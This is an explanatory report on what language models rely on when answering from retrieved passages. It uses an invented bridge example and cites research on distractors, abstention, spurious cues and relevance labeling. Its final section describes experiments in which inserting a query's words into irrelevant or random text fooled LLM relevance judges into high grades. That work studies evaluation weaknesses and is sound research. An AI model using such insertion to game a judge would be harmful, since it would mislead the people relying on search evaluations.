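# What language models use when they answer from retrieved text: answer-determining content and spurious cues

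## What happens when a language model answers from retrieved text?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of medical guidelines, and a language model receives them with the question and writes an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and connected a language model to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Without retrieval, a model relies on facts stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is hard to revise those facts or tell which of them led to an answer. People can inspect an index directly, and its owner can replace it when the facts change.

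Even when the retrieved text includes the right passage, a language model may not use it. The model's answer may depend on the sentence that settles the question, or on cues that usually accompany such sentences, such as words from the question, a familiar topic, a certain layout, or a high position in the list of retrieved passages. The answer can be the same in both cases, so researchers change the text and see how the answer changes.

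### The Tarn Bridge

From here on, this report uses one example about an invented bridge. Someone asks, "When did the Tarn Bridge open?" Suppose that it opened in 1931 and that four short passages about it exist.

- Passage A: "The Tarn Bridge carries the valley road across the lake. It opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry."
- Passage B: "The Tarn Bridge is open to walkers all year. The council closed it to lorries in 1978, when inspectors found rust in the main span."
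- Passage C: `{"name": "Tarn Bridge", "carries": "valley road", "crosses": "lake", "opened": 1931, "replaced": "ferry"}`
- Passage D: "The Tarn Bridge carries the valley road across the lake. It opened in 1954 and replaced a ferry."

Passage B is on the question's topic and contains nearly all its words and a year, but it doesn't give an opening date. Passage C gives the same facts as Passage A in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. Passage D is Passage A with one number changed.

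### From question to answer

The retriever does its main work before anyone asks anything. It turns every passage in the collection into a vector, which is a list of numbers. When the question arrives, the retriever turns that into a vector of the same length and scores each passage by the dot product of the two: multiply the numbers position by position, then add up the results. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, write the score as

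sim(q, p) = E_Q(q)ᵀ E_P(p)

Here q is the question, p is a passage, and E_Q and E_P are the two neural networks, or encoders, that produce the vectors. In their system each vector has 768 numbers. The retriever then keeps the k passages with the highest scores, which is called the top-k rule. Karpukhin and colleagues give 20 to 100 as usual values of k for a collection of 21 million passages.

As a made-up example, suppose each vector has two numbers. The question is (0.9, 0.2), Passage A is (0.8, 0.3), Passage B is (0.9, 0.1) and a passage about cheese is (0.1, 0.7). The scores are 0.78 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.23 for the cheese passage. With k = 2, A and B both go through and B ranks first, without any check for whether either passage contains an opening date.

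The encoders can place a question about a "bad guy" close to a passage about a "villain", while older keyword search, for which BM25 is the standard formula, depends on shared words. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in its top twenty for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

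*RocketQA* (2020), which presents a training method for the same design, explains that separate encoders for the question and the passage let the system compute all passage vectors in advance. This means the system computes each passage's vector without knowing the question. A reranker compensates by taking the question and one candidate passage as a single input, comparing them word by word, and producing a new score. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes a pipeline in which a quick search fetches about a thousand candidates, the reranker estimates the probability that each is relevant, and the top ten or fifty go to the component that produces the answer. Reranking a whole collection this way would take too much computation. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which describes a system for querying the clinical guidelines of NICE, the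 British body that issues health care guidance, gives the same reason for reranking only the top retrieved chunks.

A reranker may well move A above B, but it does not reliably remove passages like B. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each irrelevant passage in the top positions was to draw an answer from a model that should have declined to give one. Reranking raised the average likelihood. The paper's explanation is that an irrelevant passage that two stages of ranking have both wrongly placed near the top is more likely to mislead the model as well.

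The last component is the reader, the language model that writes the answer. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reader's prompt as three parts, P = (I, G, Q): an instruction, the grounding data (the passages passed on by the earlier components) and the question. The instruction might be, "Answer only from the passages below. If they do not contain the answer, reply that you cannot tell." The reader processes the whole prompt as one text and produces the answer piece by piece.

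### Relevance labels, parametric knowledge, distractors and abstention

A relevance label marks a passage as relevant to a query, and can come from a person, a rule or a model. Retrievers and rerankers are trained on these labels. Karpukhin and colleagues pair each training question with one relevant passage and several irrelevant ones, and training raises the relevant passage's score relative to the others. Nogueira and Cho train their reranker on passages that people had annotated for real search queries. The label applies to the whole passage, so it does not record that the passage was marked relevant because of "opened in 1931" rather than "across the lake".

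Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights, without retrieved text. The usual check is a closed-book test, which asks the model the question alone and checks its answer. Models still use parametric knowledge when they are given retrieved passages. The original system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items whose correct answer appeared in none of the retrieved documents, where a system that could only copy words from the documents would have scored zero.

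A distractor is a passage that resembles the query but does not support the correct answer. For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", Amiraz and colleagues give the example of a passage with the birth date of Lincoln's eldest son. Passage B is also a distractor. People who train rankers call such a passage a hard negative, and Karpukhin and colleagues trained on some that BM25 ranked high because they shared words with the question, although they lacked the answer. The term "hard negative" is used when a passage misleads the ranker, and "distractor" when it misleads the reader model.

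Abstention means declining to answer, which can take different forms. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle questions that have no answer, accepts "I don't know", "I am not sure", and replies that point out a fault in the question. Amiraz and colleagues have the model output the fixed string "NO-RESPONSE", which is easier to count.

How often a model abstains depends heavily on its instructions and training. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model told to answer only from the context abstained in all 147 runs when the passages were true but off topic. With no passages, the same model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, although that test needed a different instruction, so the comparison is not exact. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, found something similar for Gemma3-27B on trivia questions that it could answer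 unaided. Given a random document, the version trained to follow instructions abstained on 97.6% of the questions, while the base version, which lacks that training, answered 89.4% correctly. Given a distractor, the instruction-trained version abstained on only 61.8% of the same questions and answered 29.7% wrongly.

### What the reader should answer

Suppose the reader gets one passage at a time and should rely on the facts in that passage. It should answer 1931 when given A, and also when given C, because C states the same facts. It should abstain when given B and answer 1954 when given D.

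*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni et al., 2022) used almost the same targets to train question-answering models: the original answer for the original passage, the altered answer for an altered passage, and "unanswerable" for an empty or random passage. Passage B is a harder test than a random passage because its topic alone does not reveal that the answer is missing.

The expected answer to D is 1954, even though that date is false, because D tests whether the reader takes its answer from the passage. A reader that answers 1931 cannot have taken the date from there. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) uses similar passages to measure whether a model detects unreliable text. It places one passage like D among four that lack the answer and counts every answer as a failure, even the true one. Three small models, instructed to abstain when the context was insufficient,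 answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. Setiawan counts these repetitions as errors, but they are the expected result in a test of reliance on the supplied facts. Neither interpretation is wrong, but a reader can find the mistake in D only by comparing it with something outside D, which an instruction to use only the passage rules out. A reader that passes this test will therefore repeat false statements from its passages.

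In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a different criterion. They call a context sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in it, whether or not that answer is true, so D is sufficient and B is not. But their ideal model may combine the context with its parametric knowledge, so a model that had the date in its weights could properly answer 1931 to B. The model should abstain on B only when the answer has to come from the supplied text, as when someone wants to check a claim against its source.

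### Why a correct answer to Passage A proves little

Four imaginary readers show the difficulty. All of them answer A correctly.

| How the reader gets its answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the stated opening date | 1931 | abstains | 1931 | 1954 |
| Repeats a date from its weights | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Takes the only year in the passage | 1931 | 1978 | 1931 | 1954 |
| Uses the stated date, but only in ordinary prose | 1931 | abstains | abstains | 1954 |

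The reader that takes the only year fails only on B, and the one that needs ordinary prose fails only on C. Passage D is useful for detecting a trickier reader that is not in the table. This reader abstains on B because it finds no opening date there, but when a passage does give one, it answers 1931 from its weights instead of using that date.

Real systems have behaved in each of these ways to some degree. To check for answers from the weights, Neeman and colleagues trained a model on ordinary question-and-passage pairs and tested it twice on the same 1,365 questions, once with the original passages and once with the answer in each passage swapped for another. Accuracy was 79.3% with the original passages and 66.8% with the altered ones. The model dates from 2022, and the size of the gap may differ in later models.

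A closed-book test would catch only some of these cases. Joren and colleagues found that strong models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Many of these correct answers were to questions that the model could not answer without context, so a passage can apparently help a model reach the right answer without containing it.

An earlier, real system also behaved like the only-year reader. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about when hackers got into the Sony Pictures email system. The passage contained only one expression of time, "November 2014". The baseline system answered correctly from the full question, and it gave the same answer when it saw only the first word, "When". On SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the first two words were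 enough for a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 on 22.4% of the questions.

Models with such habits could still score well on SQuAD at that time because every paragraph contained the answer to its question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) observed in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model then only has to pick the words that seem most related to the question, without checking that the text supports them. They added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs do not answer, each paired with a paragraph containing a plausible wrong answer of the right type, much like 1978 in Passage B. The best system they tested had scored 85.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer on the old set. It scored 66.3 on the new set, even though they had trained it on questions of the new kind, while human scores went from 91.2 to 89.5. About half of the system's wrong answers to unanswerable questions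 exactly matched the plausible wrong answer.

Average accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. Yang and colleagues rewrote passages without changing the facts, as C does with A, and compared the model's answers question by question. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. When these changes roughly cancel out, overall accuracy hardly moves, so the model looks stable on a test that reports only accuracy.

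Suppose a test has ninety-five passages like A and five like B. A model that always answers with the only year in the passage scores 95%, but it is wrong every time the passage lacks the date. A doctor who asks a guideline system one question relies on that one answer, whatever the system's average score. If the retrieved passage names the right drug and condition but gives the dose for a different age group, the passage is like B, and a model that takes the dose it finds will be wrong.

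## What makes a feature of a passage causal or spurious?

A feature of a passage can determine the correct answer, change the model's output, or both. The format changes only the output for the imaginary reader that needs ordinary prose. When the other imaginary reader repeats a date from its weights, the date in the passage determines the correct answer but has no effect on the output.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction for text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. Someone can edit a review and rerun the classifier to see whether the predicted label changes. Whether the result is a fault depends on whether the edit also changes the true label.

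### Interventions on a passage

Both questions are about interventions, which change one thing and leave the rest alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes intervening from observing. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X := x)) is the probability of Y after somebody has set X to x. Rain is likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, so P(rain | umbrellas) is high. Making everyone carry an umbrella doesn't bring rain, so P(rain | do(umbrellas)) is the usual chance of rain.

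For a question q and a passage p, let A(q, p) be the answer that the passage supports, which may be "none", and let M(q, p) be the model's output. Let p′ be the passage after do(F := f′), meaning that an editor has set feature F to f′ and left everything else as it was. Then:

- F is causal if A(q, p′) ≠ A(q, p) for some f′.
- F is used if M(q, p′) ≠ M(q, p) for some f′.
- F is spurious if no change to it alters A(q, p), although F tends to accompany relevance labels or correct answers in the data.

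For a retriever or reranker, A(q, p) is whether the passage is relevant, and M(q, p) is the score. Combining the first two definitions gives four cases, shown here with edits to Passage A.

| | The model's output changes | The model's output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the supported answer | Use of a causal feature: the date becomes 1954, and the model answers 1954 | Neglect of a causal feature: the date becomes 1954, and the model still answers 1931 |
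| The edit leaves the supported answer alone | Reliance on a spurious feature: the prose becomes JSON, and the model abstains | Indifference to format: the prose becomes JSON, and the model still answers 1931 |

An answer in the top-left cell can still be wrong. If the date becomes 1954 and the model answers 1945, its output has changed, but to the wrong year.

A reader that answers with the only year in the passage has both faults. Changing 1978 to 1985 in Passage B changes its answer, although neither version gives an opening date. Changing "opened" to "closed" in Passage A removes the opening date, but the reader still answers 1931. The year is causal in A but doesn't affect the correct answer in B, so the definitions apply to a feature of a particular passage, for a particular question.

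Finding out what a model uses takes much less work than finding out what determines the answer. A researcher can test the model by running it on both versions of the passage and comparing the outputs, repeating the runs if the answers vary by chance. To find out what determines the answer, somebody has to read both versions and judge what each supports, or trust a rule to make that judgment.

### A cue that predicts relevance without causing it

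Suppose a search pairs 1,000 passages with questions, and 500 of the passages are relevant. Some have a heading that repeats words from the question.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the heading | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Without the heading | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A ranker that uses only the heading classifies 800 of the 1,000 passages correctly, an accuracy of 80%. These are the 400 relevant passages that have the heading and the 400 irrelevant ones that don't.

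In a second collection, 250 of the 500 relevant passages and 250 of the 500 irrelevant ones have headings. The same rule now classifies 250 passages in each group correctly, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. If a third collection reversed the original pattern, accuracy would be 20%.

Now go back to the first collection and have an editor add the heading to the 500 passages that lack it. No irrelevant passage gains an answer this way, so 500 of the 1,000 are still relevant:

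P(relevant | heading) = 400/500 = 0.8

P(relevant | do(heading)) = 500/1,000 = 0.5

The rule now marks all 1,000 passages as relevant and is wrong about half of them. Ordinary training does not steer a model away from such a rule. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that standard language architectures do not distinguish causes from other useful predictors.

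Veitch and colleagues describe two ways for such an association to arise. First, the two things may have a common cause. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be quicker to mark a review as helpful, so positive reviews look more helpful. Second, the way people choose the data may create the association. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will be associated with high ratings in that dataset. For the headings, a careful editor might add both headings and exact dates, or a collector might keep only some of the passages.

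### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a formula for the second route. They imagine a person who collects examples and, whenever a certain feature appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability r. If the two labels were equally common at first, the share of examples with the feature that have the "right" label becomes 1/(2 − r). For example, if the person starts with 400 relevant and 400 irrelevant passages with headings and discards three-quarters of the irrelevant ones, 400 relevant and 100 irrelevant passages remain. The relevant share is then 0.8, which matches the formula's 1/1.25 for r = 0.75. The passages without headings need a matching bias in the other direction.

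Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 0.8. It also makes weak biases easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test for them with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of examples with the feature. With p₀ = 0.5, a share of 0.52 gives a z of about 0.9 for 500 examples, which could easily be chance, and about 12.6 for 100,000, which could not.

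Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label on its own. A competent reader does not judge a film review by the word "amazing" alone, because the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants accurate ratings, but they consider it spurious when the goal is to test whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

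Gardner and colleagues applied their test to SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Many words failed the test, including common words such as "for" and "there". They then gave single words, one at a time, to a model trained on SNLI. The model's average probability for the label "follows" was 14.7 points higher for the fifty words most strongly associated with that label than for the fifty most weakly associated with it. They point out that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may be different in full sentences.

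This claim is hard to apply to Passage A. Among passages about bridges, the word "opened" surely correlates with relevance to questions about opening dates, so the correlation is spurious by this definition. But if an editor changes "opened" to "closed", the passage no longer supports an answer, so the word is causal by the earlier definition, and a reader that ignored it would do worse. Gardner and colleagues allow an exception in a footnote about a grammar dataset. They note that in phrases such as "have plenty of time", the words from "of" onwards almost always belong to the noun rather than to "have", and they do not count this as a flaw in the data. They also admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

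### Correlation and effect can each occur alone

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests the claim on a toy grammar. Every sentence has a food, a verb phrase that may be negative, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious." The verb phrase and the adjective determine whether the sentence is positive, and the food has no effect. The grammar combines foods and sentiments with these probabilities:

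P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α)/4

P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α)/4

Setting α to 0.6 gives 0.4 and 0.1, the same proportions as in the table of headings. If the words always match the grammar's choices, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" is then strongly correlated with positive sentiment but has no effect on it, since replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never turns a positive sentence into a negative one.

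The grammar can also produce an effect without a correlation. Suppose these four sentences are equally common:

- "The pizza was delicious." (positive)
- "The pizza wasn't disappointing." (positive)
- "The pizza was disappointing." (negative)
- "The pizza wasn't delicious." (negative)

In this dataset, "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear once in a positive sentence and once in a negative one, so neither word alone predicts the sentiment. But changing "wasn't" to "was" or swapping the adjectives reverses the sentiment every time. A researcher who searched for correlations between single words and sentiment would find none, and so would miss both features that determine the sentiment.

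Eisenstein concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious. The perfect balance that Gardner and colleagues ask for requires α = 0 and the same even mix of negation on both sides. The number of such conditions grows with the grammar, so real text will almost never meet them all. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) add the practical objection that stronger models keep finding smaller correlations, so balancing each individual word still leaves other correlations to exploit.

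These objections make correlation a poor definition, but it is still a useful screen. A researcher can list the features that correlate with relevance and then ask which ones would change the answer if edited. The second step requires knowledge of the task, which Eisenstein argues any definition needs. He adds that the distinction matters because some correlations are less stable than others. How often people praise pizza can easily change from one set of reviews to another, while the meaning of "delicious" is fairly stable. Similarly, publishers differ in whether they use headings, but "opened in 1931" means the same on all their pages.

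### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

The word "opened" is hard to classify because it matters only in combination with other words. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to texts that have neither, and it is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Take "supports 1931 as the opening date" as the label:

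| Feature | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format | No | No |
| The word "opened" in Passage A | Yes, unless a synonym replaces it | No |
| "The Tarn Bridge opened in 1931", as the only mention of the date | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence, when another one repeats the date | No | Yes |

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so they count "opened" as spurious because it is necessary but not sufficient. A model should ignore a feature that is neither, such as the name of a film's director in a review. It should use a necessary feature, such as the word "not", together with the words around it. They note that their definition may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any feature. If "spurious" is reserved for features that can change without changing the supported answer, then "opened" is causal, and the error is relying on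 it without the rest of the sentence.

Shared words, which retrieval relies on heavily, are mostly of the necessary kind. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor." Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence breaks the implication, but replacing "The actor" with "An actor" does not. Similarly, Passage A must name the Tarn Bridge, or something that clearly refers to it, to answer a question about the bridge. Passage B shows that the shared name is not sufficient.

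An experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows why the difference matters for training. They added an irrelevant "!!" to the end of some sentences in MNLI, another dataset for natural language inference, then balanced the labels so that neither "!!" nor the number of shared words predicted the answer. Models trained only on sentences with "!!" did about as well on sentences without it, and vice versa. Models trained on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few, even though shared words didn't correlate with the label in their training data. Pairs with many shared words need different skills from pairs with few. "It stayed cold for the whole week" implies "It stayed cold for the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, while getting from "northern part of Canada" to "a cold place" takes knowledge of the world. Balancing the data can teach a model to ignore punctuation,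 but it does not teach every way in which shared words combine with the rest of a sentence.

Necessary features are also harder to test. To check whether a model treats shared words as sufficient, a researcher keeps the overlap and changes something else that alters the label, but the model may fail because of that other change. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs that shared most or all of their words but did not follow from each other. It got 93.6% right on pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on a set built to be difficult, which included passives and words like "probably" that are rare in MNLI. The first result suggests that the model relies little on shared words, and the second suggests that it relies on them a great deal. Swapping Passage A for Passage B has the same weakness, because B lacks the date and also differs from A in many other ways, whereas swapping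 A for D changes only the year.

### When the answer appears twice

A sentence that is sufficient but not necessary, as in the last row of the table, can be misclassified by methods that measure a feature's average effect. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that classify a word as spurious if its average treatment effect, the average difference its presence makes to the label, is small. But removing "excellent" from "This movie is excellent and marvelous" leaves a positive sentence. In Amazon Kindle reviews, the average effect of positive words was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones. A fixed threshold could therefore classify "excellent" as spurious because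 reviewers often use several positive words together.

Cheng and colleagues use necessity and sufficiency instead. If a is the probability of a positive label with the word and b the probability without it, in otherwise comparable sentences, their formulas for a positive word reduce to:

average effect = a − b

PN = (a − b)/a

PS = (a − b)/(1 − b)

With made-up values of a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the average effect is 0.6 and PS is 0.86. Adding "marvelous" to every sentence might raise b to 0.8. The average effect then drops to 0.1, while PS is still 0.5 because it is calculated only over sentences that were not already positive. PN drops to 0.11, so it has the same problem as the average effect.

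The formulas assume that a given word never pushes some sentences towards a positive label and others towards a negative one. This is plausible for "excellent" but fails for "not", which can reverse a sentiment in either direction, so the method does not cover Eisenstein's main example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the method to train sentiment classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on another. The method beat ordinary training in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 4.9 percentage points, but in four of them a method based on average effects did better still. The "excellent and marvelous" case shows the weakness of average effects, but the practical gain from replacing them looks modest so far.

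When retrieved text repeats a fact, an editor should treat all mentions of it as one feature. If Passage A ended with "A plaque marks the opening in 1931", the editor would have to delete both mentions of the date to remove the answer. Likewise, if five retrieved passages all give the date, removing any one of them may not change the answer, even though the answer came from them.

### What should a good model ignore?

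Veitch and colleagues start from the feature that should not matter and ask what a model that ignores it would look like. Let Z be that feature, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If Z is format, the reader must give the same output for Passage A and Passage C. This condition rules out reliance on a spurious feature (the bottom-left cell of the two-by-two table), but it does not rule out neglect, because a reader that always answers 1931 also meets it.

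An invariant model can also lose useful information. Suppose Z is the sentiment of a product review and the model has to predict whether shoppers will find the review helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore whatever part of the length and detail comes from enthusiasm, even where using it would improve the prediction.

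Researchers can rarely observe both X(z) and X(z′), so Veitch and colleagues derived patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data. Which pattern applies depends on how the data arose. When readers vote on a review, the text causes the label. When annotators write a sentence to fit a given label, as they did for MNLI, the label causes the text. In the first case, if Z and the label are associated because of a common cause, the model's predictions should have the same distribution for every value of Z. In the second, the distribution should be the same for every value of Z among texts with the same label. A penalty during training pushes the model towards whichever pattern applies.

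In tests on Amazon clothing reviews, the ordinary model for predicting helpfulness did worse than chance once the link between sentiment and helpfulness had reversed strongly enough. Models with the right penalty did better under this reversal but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. With the wrong penalty, a model trained on data where the label caused the text became more sensitive to swapped adjectives. The method in *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) for detecting and removing spurious correlations similarly has no guarantee when the label causes the text.

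In retrieval data, the label sometimes depends on the text, as when a person reads a passage and marks it as relevant, and sometimes the text is written to fit a label, as when someone writes a misleading passage to order. A method that works on one set of relevance labels may therefore fail on another. Veitch and colleagues note that question answering has a more complicated causal structure and that it is not obvious how to extend their approach to it, so their mathematical results do not carry over to RAG. The definition of invariance still applies, because it requires only two versions of a passage and a decision about what should not matter.

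### Dates, sources and paraphrases

Whether a feature is causal or spurious depends on the question. Suppose Passage B comes from a web page dated 1979, and an editor changes the page's date to 2026. For "When did the council close the Tarn Bridge to lorries?" the supported answer is 1978 either way. For "Can lorries use the Tarn Bridge now?" the edit matters a lot, because a page from 1979 is poor evidence about the present. Yang and colleagues count a feature as spurious if changing it preserves the passage's meaning, and they include timestamps among these features. They add in a footnote that a timestamp may be causal when the question is time-sensitive, but the questions in their test generally were not.

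The source of a passage can also be either irrelevant to the answer or evidence for it. If the question is "What has the council published about the Tarn Bridge?", moving Passage A from the council's website to a travel blog changes whether the passage answers it. The source can also matter when passages conflict. A reader that has to report what Passages A and D each state can ignore their sources, but one that has to find the true opening date has good reason to prefer the council's records to an anonymous post. Even then, the source is only a guide, because official-looking addresses can easily mislead a model that always trusts them.

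Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the question and the task. Veitch and colleagues call the decision a "problem-specific judgement" and give the example of using a film's genre to predict the sentiment of a review, which may be reasonable for some uses but not others. Anyone testing for spurious features needs to state the question and the task, and a result about timestamps on one set of questions may not hold for another.

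Paraphrase raises a different difficulty, because it rarely preserves a passage's exact meaning. "It opened in 1931" could become "It dates from 1931", which might refer to the year construction finished. Reordering sentences can also make a passage harder to understand. If the two sentences of Passage A swap places, the passage begins "It opened in 1931", and the reader has to work out what "It" is.

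Yang and colleagues say that rewriting text can't completely avoid such shifts. To limit them, they keep a rewritten passage only if the wording of the correct answer is unchanged and a language model judges that the original and the rewrite each follow from the other. These checks make it more likely that the facts survived, but the checking model is doing natural language inference, the task on which Joshi and colleagues found errors for pairs with many shared words. Joshi and colleagues tested an older and much smaller model, so the error rate may be far lower now. Still, when an output changes after a paraphrase, somebody should compare the two passages before calling the change a fault, because the model may have responded to a real difference in meaning.

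### Causes and effects as the subject of a text

Researchers also use "causal" in a different sense, for texts about causes and effects. Passage B gives rust in the main span as the reason for closing the bridge to lorries. For the question "Why did the council close the bridge to lorries?", the rust is the answer, so it is causal in both senses. For "When did the council close it to lorries?", the passage still describes a cause and an effect, but changing "rust" to "cracks" leaves the answer at 1978. Some retrieval systems follow graphs of causes and effects in their subject matter, but this does not show that their answers depend on the right facts.

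Language about causes can itself be a spurious cue. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) presents a dataset in which a model has to judge whether a hypothesis about causes follows from the information given. Phrases such as "a cause for" and "a direct one", and some containing variable names, such as "for D but", appeared far more often in hypotheses that did not follow. A model could therefore score well by relying on these phrases, without working out what causes what. To check for this, the researchers reworded the hypotheses and renamed the variables, which would lower the score of a model that depended on the original phrases.

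## What do relevance labels reward, and what do retrievers learn from them?

A heading can predict relevance only in a collection where a person or a rule has already labeled passages as relevant. Every labeling method accepts some passages that don't answer the question and misses some that do.

### How a passage gets its label

Since the 1960s, researchers have tested search systems with a fixed collection of documents, a list of queries, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes four sources of these judgments: trained assessors, crowd workers, records of what searchers clicked and, most recently, language models. Trained assessors are the most expensive and make the fewest errors, while clicks cost almost nothing but are noisy and biased.

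TREC, a long-running US evaluation campaign for search systems, relies on trained assessors, who use four grades in its recent passage-search tasks. The shares below come from 4,423 labels that Rahmani and colleagues sampled from the 2023 task.

| Grade | Meaning | Share | Example for "When did the Tarn Bridge open?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Devoted to the query, with the exact answer | 9% | Passage A |
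| 2 | Some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | 18% | A long history of the lake that mentions the opening in passing |
| 1 | Related to the query, but no answer | 28% | Passage B |
| 0 | Nothing to do with the query | 45% | A passage about cheese |

Many uses of relevance grades need a yes-or-no label, which requires a cut-off. If grade 1 counted as relevant here, just over half of the "relevant" passages would not answer their query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) follows TREC's recommendation and counts only grades 2 and 3 as relevant. Even grade 3 does not guarantee a true answer. Passage D also gives an exact date, and an assessor who doesn't know when the bridge opened has no reason to grade it below passage A.

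Assessors can't read a whole collection, so they read only the documents that the competing systems rank highest, a method called pooling. Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, cite an early TREC task in which assessors took over 700 hours to judge more than 86,000 pooled documents for fifty queries, or about half a minute per document. A document that answers the query but that no system ranked highly gets no label, and evaluations usually count it as irrelevant. Assessors' standards also shift as they work. Alaofi and colleagues note that an assessor may consider a document very relevant until a better one turns up, and then grade similar documents lower.

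Training a retriever takes far more queries than TREC assessors can cover. MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of real search queries, has many queries, but most have only one marked passage among millions. Its annotators marked the passages they used to write an answer, so a marked passage may have supplied only background. The larger problem is that they left relevant passages unmarked. RocketQA examined highly ranked passages that had no mark and found that most were relevant.

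Some question sets come with answers but no marked passages. For these, Karpukhin and colleagues labeled as relevant the passage that BM25 ranks highest among those containing the answer's exact words. If the question were when the Tarn Bridge opened, this rule would accept "The Tarn Bridge Hotel opened in 1931", which gives only the hotel's opening date, and reject "The bridge opened the year after 1930", because it answers the question without containing "1931".

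### Language models as judges

Language models make relevance labels much cheaper, and TREC's 2024 task on retrieval-augmented generation used a language model to evaluate retrieval. Alaofi and colleagues compared nine models with TREC assessors on 4,222 passages, using three prompts. GPT-4o agreed with the assessors about as well as experienced human judges agree with one another.

Most of the models labeled more passages relevant than the assessors did. The assessors labeled 33% of the passages relevant. With a short prompt that gave only the grading scale, GPT-4 labeled 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. GPT-4o was an exception, at 32% with the same prompt. When Command-R+ labeled a passage irrelevant, the assessors agreed 98% of the time, but when it labeled one relevant, they agreed only 39% of the time.

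The passages that models wrongly accepted tended to contain more of the query's words. For GPT-4, they contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for the passages it correctly rejected. This is only a correlation, so Alaofi and colleagues tested it by editing passages. They started from two kinds of text that should get grade 0:

- 100 words drawn at random from a corpus of American English, which make no sense together
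- real passages that both the TREC assessors and the model under test had judged irrelevant

Each text had either the whole query inserted at a random position or the query's words scattered through it separately. Neither edit adds an answer. With the short prompt, GPT-4 still gave grade 3 to about 26% of the random-word texts once they contained the query. The whole query caused more errors than the scattered words, and the two longer prompts reduced the errors. Real irrelevant passages produced more false positives than random words did, but mostly at grade 1. Those grades are less clearly wrong than a grade 3 for random words, because a search engine had returned the passages for the query, and a passage that repeats the query word for word may well seem "related".

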